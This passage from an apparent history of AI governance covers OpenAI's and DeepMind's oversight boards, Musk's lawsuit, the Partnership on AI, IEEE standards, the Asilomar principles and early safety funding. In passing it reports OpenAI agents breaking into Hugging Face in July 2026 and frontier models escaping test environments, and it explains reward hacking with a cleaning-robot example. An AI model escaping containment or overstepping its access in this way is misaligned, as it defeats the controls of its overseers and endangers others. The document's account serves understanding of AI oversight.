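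This is more explicit than anything the founders announced in 2015. It resembles the clause Altman had wanted in the bylaws, except that two public officials now have a written commitment they can hold the company to. As in November 2023, it is unclear whether a committee could enforce a long and costly delay if the chief executive, the staff and the investors all opposed it.

### Who could stop a project

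Schuett, in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, asks what choices a company has to make when it sets up such a board, and how each affects the board's ability to reduce risk. The most important ones for long-term risk are who can stop a project, what they know about it, and who can remove them:

| Arrangement | Who could stop a project | What they knew | Who could remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board, from 2014 | The board, by one account, but only for general AI | What DeepMind told it | Never disclosed |
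| DeepMind's health panel, 2016–2018 | Nobody on the panel, which could only criticise | What it found in its reviews of the health work | DeepMind and Google, by closing the panel |
| DeepMind inside Google, since 2021 | Google's executives | Reports from their own staff | Alphabet's board, which Google's two founders can outvote as shareholders |
| OpenAI as a pure non-profit, 2015–2019 | A majority of its directors | A great deal, since some of them ran the laboratory | The other directors |
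| OpenAI with capped profits, 2019–2023 | A majority of the non-profit's directors | What Altman and his staff told them | The other directors in law, but staff and Microsoft in practice |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | The company's directors, and for releases the Foundation's safety committee | Safety reviews by the company and the committee | The Foundation's board |

On paper, OpenAI's oversight was clearly better designed than DeepMind's. Its board was public, had authority over the whole laboratory, and once used that authority against the company's most powerful person. Nobody has shown that DeepMind's ethics board ever changed a decision.

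Google's large profits gave DeepMind an advantage over OpenAI. For years DeepMind could do research without having to sell anything, whereas OpenAI needed new investors for each large expansion. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, estimated that DeepMind's running costs were about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing. He thought that OpenAI could not compete with Google on its existing funding, and that if it continued to publish anyway, it might only be helping Google for free.

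OpenAI's defence is that a pure non-profit might have kept its principles but had no influence on how anyone built general AI. This is a persuasive argument that OpenAI needed money, but it doesn't show that each concession to investors was necessary. OpenAI had given up the caps on profit by the time it was one of the most valuable private companies in the world.

Both laboratories depended on the companies that paid for their computers. Google owned DeepMind and could end the negotiations, while Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, could offer jobs to OpenAI's entire staff. A board with legal authority but no money or employees of its own can forbid something, but it has to rely on others to comply.

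### Musk's lawsuit at the end of 2026

Musk sued in 2024 to enforce OpenAI's founding promise. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying a charity, and Microsoft of helping them. He sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

OpenAI answered that it had never made a binding agreement to remain purely a non-profit, and that advanced AI required billions of dollars that donors would not provide (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*). It also claimed that Musk had supported a for-profit company under his own control and left when he did not get it (Fortune, 2024). The emails from September 2017 largely support this claim, but they do not show that he had agreed to the company the others built after he left. When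 the negotiations failed, he told them they could continue as a non-profit.

The three-week trial took place in Oakland, California. On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022, with November 2021 for a third claim. Musk said he did not understand the full extent of the change until 2023. OpenAI replied that someone so involved in its early years should have known long before, and the jury agreed.

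The jury's verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal summary that cites the court's documents, explains that this ended only the first phase of the case. Some newspapers wrongly reported that she had closed it. Under the verdict form, the jurors had to stop once they found that the claims were filed too late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promise, and the result is not an approval of what OpenAI did.

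Musk immediately said he would appeal. Because other claims were still open, he first needed the judge to issue a separate final judgment on the charity claims. She had not done so when Mondaq's summary appeared, some time after August, and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. His company xAI did appeal in a separate case that accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

The rest of the Oakland case is about competition. Musk and xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding competitors. Gonzalez Rogers doubted these claims because competition in AI is so fierce, but she asked for fuller arguments before deciding. OpenAI also has claims against Musk, which NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* describes as harassment. On 1 July, Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a retired federal judge,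 to try to settle the whole dispute. If he fails, he will help her manage the competition claims.

A separate lawsuit by Musk's companies is due to go to trial in Fort Worth, Texas, on 15 March 2027, as Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reported in late November. It concerns whether OpenAI's deal to put ChatGPT on the iPhone unlawfully excluded other chatbots. Apple settled in September on undisclosed terms. OpenAI has asked the judge to rule in its favour without a trial, arguing that the deal was not exclusive.

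## The Partnership on AI and other joint industry bodies

If DeepMind's ethics board had blocked a dangerous system, a competitor could still have built it. Between September 2016 and January 2017, three groups published principles for the whole field: five large technology companies acting together, an association of engineers, and FLI. The principles were voluntary, so their value depended on whether agreement alone would change what developers did.

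### A partnership of competitors

On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that would study good practice and explain AI to the public. It grew out of about a year of conversations between the companies' researchers, according to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016). DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz were its first co-chairs. Suleyman wrote in DeepMind's announcement, *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016), that AI needed "new models of open collaboration and accountability".

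The long-term risk groups welcomed the Partnership. IBM's representative, Francesca Rossi, was one of FLI's scientific advisers, as was Nick Bostrom. In *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*, Conn (2016) reported for FLI that Bostrom found it encouraging that companies were creating a place to discuss "what it means to be a responsible innovator".

The Partnership's board was to have ten members, five from the companies and five from universities and non-profits (Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*). When Apple joined in January 2017, each group grew to six. TechNewsWorld's *Apple Formally Joins High-Powered AI Partnership* listed the members from outside the companies, who included Jason Furman, Obama's former economic adviser, Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Dario Amodei, by then at OpenAI. Amodei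 presumably counted as independent because OpenAI was a non-profit, though it competed with Google.

With an equal split, neither side can outvote the other, but the founding companies later held a slight majority. On a list of directors that the Partnership on AI published in about 2021, seven of the 13 worked for those companies, because Google and DeepMind had a seat each. Five were outsiders, and the last was the Partnership's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay.

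The founding companies also promised to fund the organisation with an undisclosed sum over several years, though Horvitz said it would be "fiercely independent" (Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*). Companies still provided 53 percent of its revenue in 2025, and philanthropy provided the rest, according to the Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026).

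### What happened if a member broke a tenet

Members promised to "endeavor to uphold" eight principles, which appear in the Partnership on AI's *Tenets*. Four of their commitments bear on safety:

- to ensure that AI is robust and reliable and "operates within secure constraints"
- to oppose uses of AI that would violate human rights or international conventions, and to promote safeguards
- to make AI systems understandable to people
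- to build cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists

The tenets do not mention general AI or superintelligence. Horvitz said that while drafting them he sensed that lawyers at other companies were checking what the words might mean for business, but he did not think anyone felt they had compromised (Xconomy). The wording helps explain why, since the founders set no test for "robust" and a company could sincerely use the word for almost any system it released.

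When journalists asked on the day of the launch what would happen to a company that broke the rules, Suleyman and Horvitz said the Partnership was not a regulator and would not impose sanctions, Quartz reported. The Next Web asked about controlling the technology, and the Partnership's representatives replied, "We're really not here to serve those kinds of functions."

That left the Partnership on AI with persuasion and embarrassment, which work best when outsiders can see what is going on. eWeek reported that the founders promised to publish details of all their discussions and meetings. The Partnership now offers partners places in "exclusive working groups", according to its *About Us* page, so at least some discussion is not open to everyone.

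The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how little the tenets could do. OpenAI was a partner, but its agents had not operated within secure constraints. The tenets gave the Partnership no power to investigate, demand changes or fine anybody.

### The promise not to lobby

The founding companies also said that the Partnership "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". Quartz contrasted the Partnership with a coalition of self-driving car companies, formed earlier that year, which did lobby. The promise restricted the founders little, since each could still lobby for itself. Horvitz thought the Partnership's research might still help officials see where regulation was appropriate.

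The Partnership later moved much closer to government. Its own history, *Progress Through Partnership*, dates its entry into "the policy sphere" to 2023. In 2025 the Partnership helped draft the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act. It still describes itself as neither a trade group nor an advocacy organisation.

This does not clearly break the 2016 promise, because giving officials technical advice is different from pressing them to vote a certain way. But officials had reason to keep in mind that the organisation advising them got about half its money from companies, including some that the code would cover.

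### Its work on safety

The Partnership set up a working group on "safety-critical AI" in 2018. One result was SafeLife, a set of computer puzzles for studying side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. An AI agent moves around a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, and earns points for building or clearing certain patterns. Researchers compare the final grid with the one that would have developed without the agent to see what else it disturbed.

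In 2020 the Partnership supported the launch of the AI Incident Database, which now holds more than 1,000 reports of AI failures. The database is a step towards the accident investigations that Alan Winfield had praised in aviation. But aviation investigators can demand evidence from an airline, while the database relies mostly on failures that are already public, so it may never include a near miss inside a laboratory.

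People had disagreed about how openly to publish AI research that might cause harm. A 2021 paper from the Partnership gave six recommendations for anticipating such harm before publication. Meta (formerly Facebook) cited the paper when it released a large language model, OPT-175B, in 2022 (Partnership on AI's *Safety Critical AI*). This is one of the better-documented cases of a member using the Partnership's advice, but it does not show that the advice changed how Meta released the model.

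The most relevant work for long-term risk came in October 2023, when the Partnership on AI (2023) published guidance for "voluntary action" by companies that build the most capable models. The Partnership had consulted people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others. The guidance sorted models by their capabilities and by how a company releases them, and recommended precautions for each combination.

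By November 2024, *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (Partnership on AI, 2024) included a separate checklist for frontier models in "closed development", the stage before outsiders can use them. The models that escaped from test environments in 2026 were at this stage. The Partnership had recognised in advance that unreleased systems needed their own precautions, but it could not require any company to take them.

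### Who joined and who left

OpenAI was not a founder of the Partnership but joined later. OpenAI's Greg Brockman welcomed the launch, saying that "coordination in the industry is good for everyone" (HotHardware's *Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM And Facebook Form Partnership On AI*). The Partnership now has more than 150 partners, including FLI, the BBC and UNICEF. Its 2025 annual report does not list Anthropic or xAI as partners, although Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was one of the Partnership's first independent directors.

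Baidu became the Partnership's first Chinese member in October 2018 and left in June 2020. The company blamed financial constraints and said it was still discussing renewal (IndiaAI). Relations between China and the United States were deteriorating at the time, so finances may not have been the only reason. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* pointed out that the departure left the Partnership without any Chinese members. This was a serious gap for any attempt to reduce an AI race. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, has since joined, but it does not compete with OpenAI or Google to build models.

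The sharpest criticism came from Access Now, an international digital rights group. When it joined in 2019, it warned that ethical principles were only a first step and that binding safeguards were also needed (Access Now's *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*). It resigned in October 2020, saying in its letter that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" and that civil society had an increasingly small role.

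Access Now was also campaigning for a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. The Partnership was unlikely to support one, because some of its members sold facial recognition software, and an organisation that needs companies and rights groups to agree will seldom recommend that the companies give up a product. The complaint about influence is harder to dismiss, because a rights group would join in order to change companies' behaviour.

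### The Partnership in its tenth year

The Partnership's anniversary history says it has spent ten years showing that companies can build AI responsibly, provided that they "act in partnership". Finlay was more cautious when the Partnership on AI (2026) announced its plans in July, saying that the field "does not lack principles" but does lack "proof".

In her Tech Policy Press essay that month, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026), she compared AI policy to regulating road safety without speed limits, crash tests or an agreed definition of a car. She was describing the whole field, but her own organisation had worked in it for a decade. Without verified measurements of good practice, nobody can show that the tenets improved it.

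The Partnership plans to open a public "progress hub" in spring 2027, where organisations will record what they have done and what resulted. An annual report will then assess whether those actions worked. The weakness is that organisations choose what to submit, so a company has an incentive to leave out an embarrassing failure unless the report's researchers look for evidence elsewhere.

Long-term risk is only a small part of the Partnership on AI's current programme. In October 2026 the organisation opened a new area of work on AI and psychological well-being, and its plan for 2027 to 2031 focuses on trust, human connection and shared prosperity.

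### How the IEEE turned principles into standards

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, writes technical standards, including those behind Wi-Fi. In 2016 it began an initiative on the ethics of AI and autonomous systems. More than 100 people contributed to the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, which the IEEE published for public comment on 13 December that year.

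One of the draft's eight chapters covered the safety of general AI and superintelligence. Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Richard Mallah of FLI led the committee that wrote it. The committee warned that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable and autonomous, and that it might be difficult to add safety to a very capable system after building it. It recommended research on value alignment, and review boards for projects that aim to create such systems. The chapter was far more specific about long-term risk than the Partnership's tenets.

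The IEEE also had an established procedure for making principles exact:

1. Someone proposes a standard and defines its scope, and the IEEE's standards board decides whether to approve the project.
2. A working group of volunteers writes the text. "Shall" marks a requirement, and "should" marks a recommendation.
3. A wider group votes. At least 75 percent must return a ballot, and at least 75 percent of the yes and no votes must be in favour. The working group has to respond to objections.
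4. The board checks that everyone followed the procedure, and publishes the standard.

Transparency shows the difference this makes. The Partnership's members believed that people should be able to understand AI systems. Winfield led an IEEE group that had to decide what a tester would look for. He and his colleagues explained their draft in *IEEE P7001* (2021). They defined separate levels of transparency for different groups, such as users, accident investigators and lawyers. For users, the levels are roughly:

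- **Level 1:** a manual explains how the system behaves in typical situations.
- **Level 2:** users can practise with interactive training material.
- **Level 3:** the system explains its most recent action when the user asks.
- **Level 4:** it can also explain what it would do in a situation the user describes.
- **Level 5:** it explains itself continuously and adapts the explanation to the user.

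A customer can ask a company for level 3 and then test whether it delivered, which nobody can do with a belief that AI should be understandable.

Several standards followed:

| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| IEEE 7010 (2020) | Assessing a system's effects on human well-being |
| IEEE 7000 (2021) | Dealing with ethical concerns during design |
| IEEE 7001 (2021) | Transparency of autonomous systems |
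| IEEE 7003 (2024) | Bias in algorithms |
| IEEE 7009 (2024) | Fail-safe design of autonomous systems |

IEEE 7000 is a procedure for a design team. The team identifies the people a product could affect, works out which of their values are at stake, and writes requirements to protect those values. For example, the makers of a care robot might decide that privacy matters and require its camera to switch off whenever someone enters the bathroom, which a tester can check. But the team decides which values come first, so a company could follow every step and still make a poor choice.

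Of the five standards, IEEE 7009 is the most relevant to long-term risk because it covers what a system does when something goes wrong, but none of them is a standard for general AI. The IEEE kept the chapter on superintelligence in the 2017 second draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, but the 2019 edition has no such chapter. A likely reason is that a standard needs something to test, and nobody knew how to test whether a superintelligence would share human values.

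### The Asilomar principles

From 5 to 8 January 2017, FLI brought more than 100 researchers, executives and scholars to the Asilomar conference centre in California, two years after its first AI conference in Puerto Rico. The organisers had collected recommendations from recent reports by universities, governments, companies and non-profits, combined those that overlapped into a draft list of principles, and asked the participants for corrections before the meeting. At Asilomar, small groups rewrote the principles and everyone voted on the results.

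FLI kept only the principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported. There were 23, and six of them deal most directly with long-term risk or racing:

- **Race avoidance (5):** teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety.
- **Capability caution (19):** since experts disagree, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI.
- **Importance (20):** advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, and people should plan for it with matching care and resources.
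- **Risks (21):** efforts to reduce catastrophic and existential risks should be in proportion to their expected impact.
- **Recursive self-improvement (22):** systems that can rapidly improve or copy themselves need strict safety and control measures.
- **Common good (23):** superintelligence should benefit all humanity, not one state or organisation, which is almost exactly the principle that Bostrom had hoped people would spread.

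Hawking, Musk, Hassabis, Sutskever, Russell and Bengio signed the list, as did well over 1,000 other AI and robotics researchers in the following years. In 2018 the California legislature endorsed the principles in a non-binding resolution.

The 90 percent rule made the list credible as a statement of agreement, but it also favoured wording that few people could object to. In a vote of 100 people, 11 opponents could remove a principle. Participants could agree on "strict" control measures without deciding what those were or who would check them. FLI had also chosen whom to invite, so the vote did not measure agreement across the field, where Grace's survey had found much less urgency.

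People signed as individuals, so Hassabis's signature did not bind DeepMind. FLI itself concluded that the principles had not worked. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In the letter, FLI quoted the principle that advanced AI should be planned for with commensurate care, and said this was not happening. Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated xAI, a new competitor to those laboratories. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response.

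### Did voluntary bodies help?

Supporters of joint industry bodies argue that they can act faster than a legislature, which is true when they write general principles. FLI produced its list of principles in only a few months, and the Partnership published its guidance on frontier models before the European Union had finished the AI Act. But these bodies take longer to write detailed standards. The IEEE took about five years to publish its standard on ethical design, and about as long to publish one on transparency.

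Expertise is a stronger argument for joint industry bodies. In 2016 most people who understood the most advanced systems worked for the companies that built them, and the British government's evidence to MPs showed how little some officials had to contribute. Companies could also tell outsiders about problems that no regulator would know to look for. The Partnership's guidance and the IEEE's standards both gave later lawmakers a starting point.

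Voluntary bodies might also build trust between rivals. Regular meetings could plausibly reduce the enmity that makes teams careless in the race model, as long as rivals share safety techniques but not how close they are to finishing.

The Frontier Model Forum is the best place to look for evidence of such trust. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced it in July 2023 (CleanTechnica, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, & Anthropic Launch Responsible AI Partnership*, 2023), and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Only companies that develop the most advanced models can join. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their systems. This is practical cooperation between direct competitors, and it suggests that they did not see the much larger Partnership, with its rights groups and broadcasters, as the place for it.

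Neither body stopped AI companies from racing each other. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI belonged to both and competed harder than before. Even if they had wanted to agree to slow down, competition law would have made it difficult, because it restricts what rivals may agree about their products. They might have needed a government's permission, which a private body cannot give.

The most common objection is the lack of sanctions, which in biology came from a funder. In 1975 biologists met at the same centre in Asilomar to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. The following year the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines based on their work, and laboratories had to follow them to receive its grants. In 2017 the leading AI laboratories did not depend on government grants, so nobody could enforce rules on them in a similar way.

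Critics also suspected that companies were managing their reputations. Parloff thought the Partnership appeared to be aimed partly at "dispelling and defusing public concerns", and in a founding statement Amazon spoke of improving customer trust. The work could still have value, since a company that wants a reputation for safety may have to earn it. But concern for reputation also gives members a reason to prefer commitments that sound good and require little of them, such as the tenets.

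The most serious charge is that voluntary principles helped companies avoid laws. Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) that technology companies promoted ethics as an alternative to legally enforceable restrictions. The timing fits, because the Partnership appeared two weeks before the White House advised against broad regulation, but nobody has shown that the Partnership caused that advice. MIRI, which had no products to protect, had also opposed broad regulation.

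Events in Europe count against the strongest version of the charge. The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, after years of voluntary principles, and the Partnership then helped write a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply. Meta, one of the Partnership's founders, refused to sign the code in 2025 but still had to obey the Act.

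## Who paid for safety research

When the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, no funder had yet invited mainstream academics to apply for grants on AI safety. Private donors supplied most of the money that followed. A small circle of people wrote the research agenda, chose the projects and carried out much of the work. In January 2017, researchers meeting at Asilomar agreed that people should plan for advanced AI with care and resources that match its importance.

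### An open letter that sceptics could sign

The Puerto Rico conference "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" led to the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and recommended more research to make increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial.

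More than 8,000 people signed the open letter, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, DeepMind's three founders, and Yann LeCun, who headed Facebook's AI laboratory. Oren Etzioni also signed, though he later argued that newspapers were exaggerating the danger.

The signatories could all support the letter because it avoids the points they disagreed on. It does not mention superintelligence or human extinction, gives no dates and contains no request to slow down. Someone who expected general AI within ten years and someone who thought it would never arrive could both want a self-driving car to do what its passengers intended. An AAAI panel had reached a similar compromise in 2008–09. Its members were mostly sceptical about an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems.

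The signatures are good evidence that leading researchers wanted this work done, but they reveal little about how dangerous those researchers thought AI was. Many signatories also stood to benefit from new research money.

### What the research priorities covered

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), an article with the same title as the letter, gave examples of the research the letter's signatories had in mind. Some were about economics and law. For instance, even if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths.

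The technical research fell under four headings, each with a near-term and a long-term version:

| Heading | Near term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: did I build the system right? | Prove that software meets its formal requirements | Prove this for a system that modifies itself |
| Validity: did I build the right system? | Find mistakes in the requirements | Have a system learn values that nobody can write down in full |
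| Security | Keep attackers out | Contain a system that might itself cause harm |
| Control: can I fix it? | Transfer control safely between a car and its driver | Build systems that do not resist changes or being switched off |

A verification proof shows that if the surroundings meet condition φ, the system's behaviour meets requirement ψ. Even when the proof is correct, the system can do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is not what people want. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the designer should have asked for a clean floor. The robot can meet its requirement by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt.

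They justified the long-term research by comparing it to home insurance. A house probably won't burn down, but the chance is high enough to make a modest payment sensible. The comparison omits one difficulty, which is that an insurer pays after a fire, whereas research may never produce anything useful. A fuller calculation would be that research is worth its cost c if

p × q × L > c

where p is the probability of the danger, q is the chance that the research prevents it, and L is the loss. Suppose that p is 1 percent, q is one in 10,000 and L is $100 trillion. The research would then be worth up to $100 million. Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars was partly a doubt about q. Nobody had a good estimate of q, and any error in it changes the answer in proportion.

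FLI also gave potential applicants a longer list, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. Its topics included tripwires that would detect dangerous behaviour and ways to tell whether a system intends to deceive people.

### Musk's $10 million and the first grants

Musk announced a $10 million donation to FLI on 15 January 2015. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". FLI planned to award about $6 million in the first round and keep the other $4 million for whichever areas later looked most promising.

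Nearly 300 teams applied. On 1 July FLI announced that 37 of them would share about $7 million over up to three years. Open Philanthropy, an organisation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided the extra $1,186,000. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), its staff had concluded that FLI would otherwise have to reject promising proposals.

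The projects included:

- work by Benja Fallenstein of MIRI on keeping the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values
- three projects, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford, on systems that learn what people want by observing their behaviour
- a study by Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University of how a system can notice that it is in a situation its designers did not anticipate
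- work by Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon on systems that explain their decisions
- a study by Michael Webb of Stanford of AI's economic effects
- a project led by Heather Roff on human control of weapons

Some of this was research on long-term risk, but much of it would also have interested people sceptical of that risk. The largest award was $1.5 million (Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers*, 2015). It went to an Oxford–Cambridge policy centre that Bostrom helped lead and that he said would focus "explicitly on the long-term impacts of AI" (Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*). AI Impacts received a much smaller award of $49,310, which Grace expected to support a part-time researcher for about a year (*New funding for AI Impacts*, 2015).

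FLI had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy thought this might have discouraged strong teams at leading institutions, some of which withdrew, and might partly explain why few of the winning projects dealt with deep learning. The gap was unfortunate because deep learning became the basis of the most capable systems of the next decade.

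### Why Open Philanthropy made AI a priority

Open Philanthropy had been investigating AI risk before the Puerto Rico conference and paused its inquiry when it learned of the event (GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*). In May 2016 its head, Holden Karnofsky, announced that the subject would be a major priority that year. He was concerned with "transformative AI", which he defined roughly as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did (Karnofsky 2016, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

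Open Philanthropy chose causes by how important they were, how much other funders neglected them, and whether money could help. Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that his main doubt had long been whether money could help, because he thought future AI would be too different from current systems for early technical work to be useful. He changed his mind after discussing specific research problems with experts, and because he came to believe there was at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

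Karnofsky's forecast was close to the White House's. Holdren and Smith used the words "very unlikely" that October, which is how many people would describe a 10 percent chance. But the White House took such odds as a reason to wait, while Karnofsky thought that even 20 years left little time, because a funder may need that long to build up a field of research.

Karnofsky also thought a funder could easily do harm, since publicity might lead to inaccurate reporting and then to premature regulation. He was therefore closer on regulation to MIRI and the White House than to Musk, whose donation had started the grants programme.

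### The Cambridge and Berkeley centres

In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, gave £10 million for a centre at Cambridge to study the opportunities and challenges of AI (Oxford Martin School, *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015)). The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in October 2016 with funding for ten years. Huw Price and Zoubin Ghahramani led it from Cambridge, with Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley (Ó hÉigeartaigh, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (2015)).

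Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016, with $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy over five years. The center planned to study value alignment, including how to learn what people want when they are inconsistent. The grant came to $1.1 million a year, while Russell estimated that the center could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later on (Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016)). A 2021 renewal raised the funding to about $2.4 million a year (Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021)).

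In March 2017 Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant to OpenAI, $30 million over three years, so safety money was now also funding a laboratory competing to build general AI. Open Philanthropy expected to benefit mainly from influence over OpenAI, whose board Karnofsky joined.

### What company researchers contributed

The best-known technical paper of the period, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), came largely from companies. Three of its six authors worked at Google and one at OpenAI, and the others were at Stanford and Berkeley. *Concrete Problems* studied accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It illustrated five problems with the cleaning robot that the White House later borrowed, and grouped them by where the design goes wrong. In side effects (the robot breaks a vase) and reward hacking (it covers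 up a mess instead of cleaning it), the designer has given the robot the wrong goal. In scalable oversight (it has to decide what to do with a lost phone), the designer knows the right goal but can't check the robot's work against it often enough. In safe exploration (it puts a wet mop in a socket) and distributional shift (it brings habits from one workplace to another where they are dangerous), the goal is right but the robot's learning goes wrong.

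Designers could penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but they can't list every object in every room. They could instead penalise any difference between the room now and the room at the start, but the robot would then have a reason to stop people from moving things. A better method, which the SafeLife puzzles later used, compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can also be dangerous, for example if the robot is already holding a heavy box.

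Another possibility was to limit the robot's influence over its surroundings. One existing measure of influence is the number of outcomes a robot can choose between. By that measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes gives very little influence, because the only choice is whether to press it. A robot that loses points for having influence might also break the vase to remove the option of breaking it later. Amodei and colleagues presented such ideas as starting points for experiments.

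Chris Olah, one of the lead authors, wrote that most earlier discussion of AI safety had been "very hypothetical and speculative" (Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*). The paper acknowledged the debate about superintelligence but argued that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence. This mattered in 2016, when Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, watched the White House events and noticed how often researchers insisted that the talks should cover only short-term issues.

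Both sides could discuss the five problems, and officials could recommend work on them without taking a position on Bostrom's argument. Within days of the paper's publication, Karnofsky added a link to it to his case for funding. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the five problems and the robot. But agreement on terms did not settle how much to spend on the research.

### How small the sums were

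The National Science and Technology Council put federal spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015. The private grants were tiny by comparison:

| Money | Total | Average per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's first round | About $7 million | $2.3 million over three years | 37 projects, including work on jobs, law and weapons |
| Leverhulme grant | £10 million, or about $15 million | $1.5 million over ten years | A centre for both near-term and long-term questions |
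| Berkeley grant | $5.6 million | $1.1 million over five years | A centre focused on value alignment |
| Federal AI research, 2015 | About $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | Unclassified research on AI and related technology, for any purpose |
| Google's purchase of DeepMind, 2014 | £400 million, or about $660 million | Does not apply | The reported price of one company |

The three private grants averaged about $5 million a year, so the federal government was spending about 220 times as much on AI research. Some federal projects dealt with reliability and security, and some of the private money paid for studies of jobs, so this ratio does not compare spending on making AI powerful with spending on making it safe. The private total also leaves out the existing budgets of FHI and MIRI, the salaries of company researchers such as Olah, and donors' pledges to OpenAI.

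Google paid more than 90 times as much for DeepMind as FLI awarded in its entire first round of grants. Google was paying for the company's staff, technology and prospects, so the price is not directly comparable to grant funding.

### Why private donors moved first

Private donors could act quickly. FLI announced its grant winners less than six months after Musk promised the money. Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, for a grant of roughly $7–10 million. The last deadline for proposals was in January 2017, and he could not expect a decision until months later, so Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for one.

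Donors also needed to persuade fewer people and could accept a high chance of failure. A public agency usually asks specialists to compare proposals, and a panel drawn from the researchers in Grace's survey would probably have favoured other work. An official would also have had to defend the spending to politicians, which would have been hard when AAAI was telling the White House that most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. Karnofsky wrote that some government funders were interested but seemed to work "under heavy constraints".

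The federal government funded a little safety research. Its military research agency, DARPA, was giving Russell about $280,000, compared with the $340,000 he received from FLI. The White House's research plan also called for work on safety but set aside no money for it.

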